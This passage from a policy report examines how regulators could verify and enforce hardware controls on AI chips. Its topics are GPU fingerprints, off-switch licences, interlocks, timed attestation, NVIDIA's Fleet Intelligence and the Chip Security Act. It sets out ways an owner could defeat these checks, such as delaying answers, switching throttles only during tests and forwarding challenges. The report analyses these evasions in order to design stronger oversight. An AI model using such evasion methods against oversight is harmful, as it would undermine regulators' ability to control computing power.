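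Each GPU ran the test ten times with each of two seeds, with eight runs used for enrolment and two for checking. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs gave 100%. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used a web page to tell apart otherwise identical GPUs by differences in the speed of their execution units. GPUs of the same model therefore seem to differ measurably, at least in small groups.

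A regulator would need more than this. The program always picked the closest match among the 24, so Tee and Happel did not test whether it could reject an unenrolled GPU. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after a GPU is restarted or transported. They also warn that the method is insecure if the owner can simulate the GPU quickly enough, which is how attackers defeated arbiter PUFs. Enrolment would be manageable, taking about 23 minutes per GPU for 60 seeds at eight runs each, which is enough for a monthly check over five years.

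Speed is the larger obstacle. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a move of 1,000 km adds only 10 milliseconds of signal travel, a third of one percent of that time. An owner could make up the difference by running the GPU slightly faster than normal. The US research organisation MITRE reported in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* that its timed software checks could detect, over an office network, altered code that slowed them by an average of 1.7%. On a 2.9-second test, that slowdown would correspond to a move of about 4,900 km.

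A regulator cannot reliably locate a chip by timing a signature and then asking for a fingerprint to confirm the chip's identity. If the owner has copied the key, a computer in Malaysia can supply the fast signature while the GPU in Shanghai supplies the slow fingerprint. The fingerprint could replace the key in a location check only if the chip could produce it within a few milliseconds and no other machine could produce it that quickly.

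## Testing whether the control still works

A GPU with a rewired usage meter can still pass every identity, firmware and location check. To find out whether the control still works, the regulator needs evidence of what the GPU does when its licence runs out.

### Controls that stop the chip unless someone renews them

A regulator can't rely on ordering a distant GPU to stop, because the owner can block the message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore concludes that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to shut the chip down remotely. The chip counts down to a halt unless it receives a renewal, so the owner has every reason to let renewals through.

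O'Gara and colleagues divide RAND's offline licensing into a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows the chip when the count reaches the limit. Petrie's version meters clock cycles, but a meter could also count energy, hours of use, multiplications or data sent to memory. Counting several of these quantities makes tampering harder, since an owner who froze the cycle counter would leave an energy reading that didn't match it. The H100 already counts many of them. Ansari considers adapting its counters the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

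Intel On Demand already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue similar licences for AI chips, so that it could pause large training runs by declining to renew them.

A single meter and a single throttle give the owner two small targets. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead spreads thousands of independent security blocks across the chip. Each block works as follows:

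1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a 128-bit random nonce, which the chip sends to the authoriser, usually through the owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its own small but essential job, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right.

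A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

To run the chip without a licence, the owner would have to bypass the blocks without breaking the logic beside them. Suppose a laboratory has a 99.9% chance of bypassing each block, and one mistake ruins the chip. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But this assumes that each block needs a separate edit. A flaw in the shared design could open all of them at once, and so could forged licences if someone broke the signature scheme. The owner might also find useful computations that avoid the blocks, so auditors would have to check that several blocks guard every route through the chip.

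To defend against forgery, the design can mix blocks that use different signature schemes with some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. Forging the next licence would take around 2^25 guesses, or about a year if the block allows one guess a second.

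### When the requests stop

When a GPU stops requesting licences, the regulator can't tell whether the chip is broken, in storage, or running without its control. The regulator learns little more from continued requests. An off-switch block that only checks signatures holds no secret key that a thief could steal, but without one it can't sign its requests. The nonce it sends is just a random number, so an owner who had removed the control could have an ordinary computer send random numbers every day and discard the licences.

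The GPU could sign each request with its identity key. The regulator would then know which chip sent the request, but not whether that chip needed the licence to run. A possible extension of the off-switch design would come closer to showing this by having each block sign a log of the operations it has allowed.

The regulator can also compare licence requests with the site's electricity use. If 1,000 B200s stop requesting licences because they are idle, electricity use should fall by up to 1.2 megawatts. If it stays the same, the owner may have removed the controls or installed other machines, and the regulator has a reason to ask which. Ansari classes power monitoring as ready for coarse checks, though it cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulations.

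Requests might also stop because the owner has saved up licences. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a licence counts cycles, an owner can secretly leave a chip idle and keep the allowance for later. They suggest requiring usage reports. Embedded off-switches make saving harder because their allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, but every restart then needs a new licence.

Sending the nonces is also difficult, because 128-bit nonces from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per renewal and some data centres allow no outgoing connection. In one variant, each block combines its own number with a count of the licences it has used, instead of generating a random nonce. An authoriser who kept the same count could in principle issue licences without receiving anything from the chip. Each block would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory to count daily licences for five years.

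Ansari puts embedded off-switches in the same category as other hardware-enforced licensing: plausible, but with no working prototype.

### A second processor that watches the first

FlexHEG uses a separate guarantee processor to observe the AI chip and sign reports about it. This processor's design can be public even if the AI chip's is secret. How far a regulator can trust the reports depends on where the processor is installed. On a plug-in card, it could read the AI chip's memory through the server, but the data would pass through several components, and an owner who controlled one of them might supply false readings.

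Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator (the AI chip). If the licence expires at noon, the interlock cuts off the traffic and signs a record of how much data crossed after noon. The regulator no longer has to trust the accelerator's own meter and throttle, because the accelerator is of little use for training without new data or contact with other chips. They treat the accelerator as a black box, so the same interlock could work with different makes of chip.

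The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's cores, the more it sees and the faster it has to be. It may also need to encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for an H100 show how the cost varies:

| Traffic the interlock handles | Data per second | Cost of encrypting it, as a share of the H100's computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
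| Between GPUs, over NVIDIA's NVLink | 900 GB | 3% |
| To the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Outsiders could most easily add an interlock at the network card, which data centres can already replace. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. But in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, and that traffic never reaches the network card. The interlock would therefore miss most of the traffic from a training run small enough to fit in one rack.

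Even an interlock that monitors all the traffic cannot observe the computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest having the owner declare each operation and the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the results. They want the processor to be about as fast as one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 cores, so it might recheck one block of results in 192. At that rate, it would usually miss a single false block, but the chance of it missing all of 1,000 false blocks is about 0.5%.

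To enforce a limit on the total computation in a training run, the interlocks must share their counts. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, though the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, which takes about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

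The interlock then becomes the main target. An enclosure has to stop the owner from adding a path around the interlock. Ansari warns that the interlock is a single point of failure and that nobody has published its effect on performance. To guard against a dishonest supplier, Petrie and Aarne suggest taking a majority vote among guarantee processors from three manufacturers. An early FlexHEG prototype works from detailed power measurements and is still far from controlling an accelerator's data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with the hardware built in would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after development starts. For a project starting in December 2026, that would be between 2030 and 2034.

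### Sending an expired licence

A regulator can also test the throttle directly by sending an expired licence, or none, and checking that the GPU slows down. Under RAND's scheme, a job that normally takes three seconds would then take five minutes. To check how the firmware reads licences, the regulator can send some with a false signature, an old serial number or another chip's identifier, all of which the GPU should refuse.

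Over a network, however, the owner can fake the slowdown. If the GPU finishes in three seconds, the owner can hold back the answer for five minutes.

To test whether the control still works, the regulator needs a measurement that the owner doesn't control. An inspector could time the GPU on site, or an interlock could record its traffic. The GPU's firmware could also sign counters that show how many operations ran after the licence expired, but this works only if the owner has left at least one of those counters intact.

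A five-minute test each month takes up about 0.01% of a GPU's time. In a large training run, though, one slow GPU can hold up all the others. If the test delayed 16,000 GPUs, the number Meta used to train Llama 3, it would waste about 1,300 GPU-hours. Testing during interruptions would waste less GPU time, and Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

### A checksum with a time limit

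Timing works better for catching an owner who needs extra time to cheat. Software-based attestation uses timing to check whether a program on the GPU has been altered. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. The verifier sends a random challenge, which the program uses to calculate a checksum of its own code. An owner who has altered the program needs extra instructions to hide the change, for example to redirect reads to an unaltered copy of the code. The program is designed to keep the whole GPU busy, so those instructions slow it down. The verifier accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives within the time limit.

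The genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which they expected genuine runs to exceed about 0.5% of the time. They then added one instruction that did nothing to the program's main loop. Because the loop ran 100,000 times, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, exceeded the limit.

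This version is still open to an attack in which the owner runs an altered program while calculating the checksum from a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent that, Ivanov and colleagues made the program rewrite some of its own instructions as it ran. The A100 has no quick way to reload changed instructions, so the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, leaving capacity an attacker might use. Another version reached full speed, but the verifier needed 8 to 39 minutes to check one answer, depending on the processor. Ivanov and colleagues think GPU manufacturers could solve this.

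The verifier runs in an Intel TEE on the same machine as the GPU, because ordinary variation in internet delays could hide a difference of a few milliseconds. A regulator therefore has to trust a TEE in the owner's building. The owner could also forward the challenge to a newer GPU in the next rack. If that GPU were twice as fast, it would finish about a quarter of a second sooner, and the forwarding would take only microseconds. Ivanov and colleagues suggest making the test so short that a faster GPU cannot make up for the network delay, but this is difficult when the two GPUs are so close together.

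SAGE also assumes that the GPU's hardware is sound. A GPU with a disconnected throttle would still calculate the right checksum on time, so SAGE can't show that a hardwired control works. But a regulator could in principle use SAGE during an agreed pause to keep unlicensed GPUs fully occupied with checksums, which would leave them no capacity to train a model. The regulator would have to rule out forwarding and accept the cost of the electricity.

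### Behaving well only during the test

An owner who knows when a test is coming can restore the control beforehand and disable it again afterwards. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A GPU's owner could put a switch in the wire to the throttle and close it only for tests. SAGE has a similar weakness. Its guarantee ends when the checked program finishes, and the owner can then load something else.

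Choosing random times helps only if the test looks like normal operation. If test licences come from an unusual address, the owner's software can watch for that address and close the switch. A better test is to withhold an ordinary renewal. The owner can't tell whether this is a test or a real refusal, so they have to let the GPU slow down every time to be safe. Some tests also have to be long, because if none lasts more than an hour, the owner can let the GPU slow down for an hour and then return it to full speed.

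Petrie and Aarne use a similar idea to reduce the work of checking messages between chips. Every message appears to carry a signature, but only a secret, random subset of the signatures are genuine, and the receiving chip checks some of those. The cryptographic hardware runs all the time, so its activity doesn't reveal which signatures are genuine. They also suggest rechecking old usage records with improved methods, so an owner who evades current tests could still be caught by later ones.

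### How many GPUs to test

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the GPUs have disabled controls, and each of these has a probability $q$ of passing a test. If the regulator picks a GPU at random for each test, the chance that $n$ tests find nothing is

$$\left(1 - f(1-q)\right)^n$$

If 1% of GPUs are altered and every altered GPU fails, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 tests. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

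| Share of GPUs altered | Altered GPUs always fail | Half of them pass | 99% of them pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 299,572 |

When the total number of GPUs is large, it hardly affects how many must be tested. The off-switch design is mainly meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If those were hidden among a million, they would make up 1%, and 299 good tests would probably find one. Finding a few altered chips is much harder. If 0.1% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre were altered, which is ten chips, the regulator would have to test about 2,590 different GPUs to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

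These figures assume that the regulator chooses the GPUs and the owner has to produce them. If the owner can report a chosen GPU as broken, the regulator has to count that GPU as a possible failure.

### What a pass is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a particular GPU's control is intact. If an intact GPU always passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

$$P(\text{intact} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

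For $p = 0.95$, a pass has these effects:

| Chance that an altered GPU passes ($q$) | Probability that the control is intact after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 |

Firmware attestation belongs in the first row when the suspected change is a rewired circuit. The regulator learns nothing about the circuit by repeating it. The expired-licence test also belongs there if the owner controls the timing and knows to delay the answer.

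With $q = 0.5$, ten passes would raise the probability to 0.99995 if the tests were independent, but they may not be. If 0.5 is the chance that the owner has found a reliable way to cheat, an owner who passes once will pass all ten times, and the probability stays at 0.974. The regulator would learn more from a different kind of test, such as an interlock record or an unannounced measurement on site, than from another repetition.

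The starting value of $p$ also matters. If a GPU came through an unknown reseller and the regulator puts $p$ at 0.5, a pass with $q = 0.5$ raises $p$ only to 0.67.

Intact GPUs sometimes fail as well. Suppose a test has SAGE's false-failure rate of 0.5%, and ten GPUs out of 10,000 are altered. Testing all 10,000 would produce about 50 false failures and at most ten real ones, so a GPU that failed would probably be intact. If the false failures were random, a second test would clear nearly all the intact GPUs, since the chance of an intact GPU failing twice in a row is 1 in 40,000.

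## Use in export controls and international agreements

Licensed GPUs are still a proposal, so no regulator has had to test one. Location reporting, a simpler chip-level control, is further along. NVIDIA already collects location reports from some customers, and in December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring regular checks that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden countries.

### Fleet Intelligence

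NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as an optional service and became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, NVIDIA said that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that "neoclouds" outside the US would have to use it. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs.) The service is meant to let these companies show auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, which GPUs they have and where.

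The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on the host computers. As NVIDIA describes it, the agent streams readings of power use, temperature, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. It also sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. This check runs once a day or when the operator asks. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service estimates location from the readings and the time messages take to travel.

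Fleet Intelligence answers some of the regulator's five questions much better than others:

| Question | What Fleet Intelligence provides |
| --- | --- |
| Which chip is answering? | The GPU's own signature, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| What firmware does it run? | A pass or fail against NVIDIA's reference values, on the same two generations |
| Is the answer current, and where does it come from? | A daily check, and a location judged partly from network delays |
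| Has anyone altered the hardware? | Very little, since a rewired circuit does not change the measurements |
| Does the control still act? | Nothing, because these GPUs have no licence check to test |

The service also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it does not attest those GPUs, even though they can sign reports. For Hopper, NVIDIA therefore relies on data from the agent, which runs on a computer that the operator controls. The agent's source code is public so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest operator could use that code to write a program that falsely reports H100s as present after they have left the building. This gap matters because the US government still allows H200 sales to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

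On the newer chips, the location check is much more reliable if the GPU signs the timed message than if the host agent responds to it, because someone could move the GPU and leave the host in place. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its technical description how the check works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPU or the host responds.

Three parties may see the results. The operator has a dashboard and can download reports. NVIDIA receives the readings and judges the measurements. BIS sees what the operator shows it in an audit. An auditor would do better to get the verdict directly from NVIDIA, because the operator could have edited the downloaded file. Either way, BIS relies on NVIDIA as verifier, and NVIDIA earns its money from the companies it is checking.

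NVIDIA's description of the new requirement names no penalty for an operator who stops reporting, and Voltgrid News found that the company had given no start date either. The agent only reads data, so it can't slow or stop a GPU. NVIDIA could send someone to inspect the site or refuse to sell the operator more chips. It says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

A company that wants to grow has reason to fear being refused future sales. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly install the tool if that helped its customers get approved. A front company that already has all the GPUs it ordered would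 have no such reason to keep the agent running.

### The Chip Security Act

NVIDIA can drop its requirement at any time, and the requirement applies to only one class of customer. The Chip Security Act would create a legal requirement covering all exports of advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions of it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that the US needed confidence that its chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

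The amendments made the bill looser and slower. The original Senate text, from the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require every covered chip to carry a mechanism that verifies its location. The March 2026 text asks for a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and it counts physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the amended bill, lists four kinds:

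- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted landmark server times the chip's replies
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can establish location "with significant confidence"

In the March version, Commerce chooses which kind to require and needs to require only one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes much of that version and compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted passages support the dates. The last column assumes that the president signs the bill in December 2026.

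| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies have to report failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Must, if it finds them appropriate | May, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

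Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows the audit date can bring GPUs back for the day. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice for this reason.

The March text has a stricter reporting rule than the July 2025 draft. The draft required an exporter to tell BIS about a chip after obtaining credible information that someone had moved it, diverted it or tampered with it. The March text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. An exporter would therefore have to report a GPU that stopped responding, even if it had received no information suggesting diversion or tampering. The rule must first allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If Commerce set that time at a month, a smuggler would also have a month before the exporter had to report the chip.

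None of this would require a licence check. Under a clause in the July 2025 draft, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a set area) or anything else that might hinder the chip's functions. The draft also would not direct Commerce to mandate location hardware on the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group that supports the bill, quotes the same clause under a heading that says the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". However, the clause only stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to install a kill switch, and does not prohibit one.

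By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Act as part of it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported the same day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote within the week. The negotiators may have changed the March deadlines. The Act has no legal force until both chambers pass the defence bill and the president signs it.

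### Is it feasible, and is it worth the money?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chip companies, including NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

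Foster has an interest in the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But less than three weeks after the interview, NVIDIA announced that it would require a location tool of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the "infeasible" claim. The association's concern about testing is still valid, because a company can build a check that finds honest customers' GPUs without knowing how well it would work against a smuggler who has studied it. The association also represents companies that have less software in place than NVIDIA.

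CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a longer assessment by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in 2026. Feldgoise explains the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026). The group assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip: GPS, the layout of the networks it connects to, and timed pings. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria, and all the others fell short on security.

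By that standard, Fleet Intelligence counts as ping-based verification only if the GPU signs the messages that NVIDIA times. Otherwise, it is closer to inventory software that shows GPU locations on a map.

The CSET group simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is a strong result for a model, but the model varies only the factors its builders thought to include, and nobody knows how much effort smugglers would put into beating a check that doesn't exist yet. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The group would still use inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

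The amount of smuggling is uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which is a minimum. By one estimate, over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the roughly 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers.

BIS would also need staff to act on the results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. An unanswered ping will not locate a GPU that has already been moved, but BIS can use it to decide which company to call first. This may be most of the ping's value to an agency that can visit only a few sites a year.

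### Agreements between states

Export rules mainly govern where chips are, while an agreement between the United States and China on AI would more likely govern what the chips do. For example, it might require each side to tell the other before training a model above a certain size. A GPU in a declared Chinese data centre would be where it should be, and its location report would help inspectors count it but would not show what it was training.

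*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of verification that an international AI agreement could combine. The first is security features built into the AI chips, including attestation and usage meters. The second and third are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The remaining three depend on people and include whistleblower protection programmes. Baker and colleagues consider the six layers largely independent, so a state would have to defeat several at once. But many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against attacks.

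Hypothetical odds show how much independence matters. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers were fully independent, the chance that all six would miss it is less than 2%. But if a state trains its forbidden model in a secret data centre on undeclared chips, the first three layers cannot detect it because they are all attached to declared chips. The chance of a miss then rises to 12.5%. Better attestation would not lower that figure, but a tip from an engineer might.

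On-chip evidence is most useful at declared sites, between inspections. Signed reports could reveal within days that chips had been moved, as in the transfer from Malaysia to China that CNAS described. An inspector can open a server and find a rewired meter that signed reports would not reveal. Using both, inspectors can visit less often and know which machines to check.

In April 2026, Ansari rated coarse power monitoring as ready, but on-chip meters and licences as either weak against a hostile owner or still at the research stage. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on electricity records, inspectors and informants. It could add evidence from the chips about their workloads later, probably not before 2030 if Petrie and Aarne are right about how long new hardware takes to reach the frontier.

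China also makes its own AI chips, and American inspectors would have as little reason to trust the root of trust in a Huawei chip as Chinese inspectors have to trust the one in an NVIDIA chip. A separate device that both sides have examined avoids part of this problem, because it can monitor either company's chips from outside. This is one advantage of the narrow-purpose hardware that Harack and colleagues propose.

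### What users and buyers object to

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence collects data only on the state of the machines, not customer data or models, but this can still reveal what an operator is doing. If thousands of GPUs run at full power for weeks, anyone with the readings can see that the operator is training a large model, roughly how large it is, and how often the run breaks down. A competitor would pay for that information, and a foreign government might want it too.

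The operator can check what data the agent sends out, because the agent is open source and can write a sample of its output to a local file. A location check needs much less data than Fleet Intelligence collects. A landmark server needs the GPU's identity, a signed nonce and its arrival time, and could do without utilisation or temperature. Choosing what to collect is harder under a treaty that limits training, because the readings that would reveal a violation also reveal a company's business.

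Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals too little about who uses it. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American business there or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, because a location check would give the same result in both cases. US officials are dealing with this problem separately, through licences for remote access to chips. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

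When a government buys GPUs that need a renewable licence to run, the foreign government that issues the licences gains some power over any hospitals, banks or armed forces that use them. Under Petrie's sample licence, a GPU would halt within about eight days of a refusal to renew, whether the reason was a treaty violation or an unrelated dispute over tariffs. Buyers should find location reports much easier to accept, because the reports give the foreign government information but do not let it stop the chip.

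The two sides could share the power to renew a licence. The buyer's government might hold one of several signing keys, or a treaty body might issue licences under rules that neither side can change alone. Longer licences would leave time for an appeal. These arrangements protect the buyer only from actions taken through the official procedure. They don't help if the chip contains a backdoor that the buyer doesn't know about.

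In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied having any back doors, and its slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." entered the debate in Washington too. Chinese state media treated the Chip Security Act as further evidence of back doors. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) added that tracking mechanisms had reportedly been found in some US exports already. That probably refers to reports that US officials had hidden trackers in certain server shipments. Those trackers are separate devices, so they aren't evidence about the chips' own circuits. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

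A publicly known location check is not a back door in the usual sense, because it is not hidden. But NVIDIA cannot prove that the chip has no hidden functions without opening its source code and layout to inspection. Publishing the agent's code helps only a little, since a suspicious customer could already have monitored the agent's network traffic.

In the United States, R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a related worry that the Act would create a new attack surface, meaning more places for an intruder to break in. It also argues that putting the Act in the defence bill has cut short the debate. The security risk depends on the mechanism. A GPU that only signs a nonce gives an intruder little to exploit, but one that obeys a remote order to stop would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to switch off a rival's data centre. No US law or bill yet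 requires a GPU to obey such orders.

The Act would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover a GPU that is already abroad and stays with its owner, or one that a smuggler sold in 2025. Software can still be added to some of these chips, because operators can install the Fleet Intelligence agent on machines they already have. A licence check would need new firmware, which the owner has good reason to refuse, and new circuits can't be added to an existing chip.

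Suppliers have some influence over old machines, because owners may need repairs, updates and more chips. Old GPUs also matter less as better ones arrive. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, chips from before the start date would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. That eighth may still be enough for a very large training run if one owner can gather it in one place, so an agreement would need some other way to find those chips, starting with sales records and inspections.
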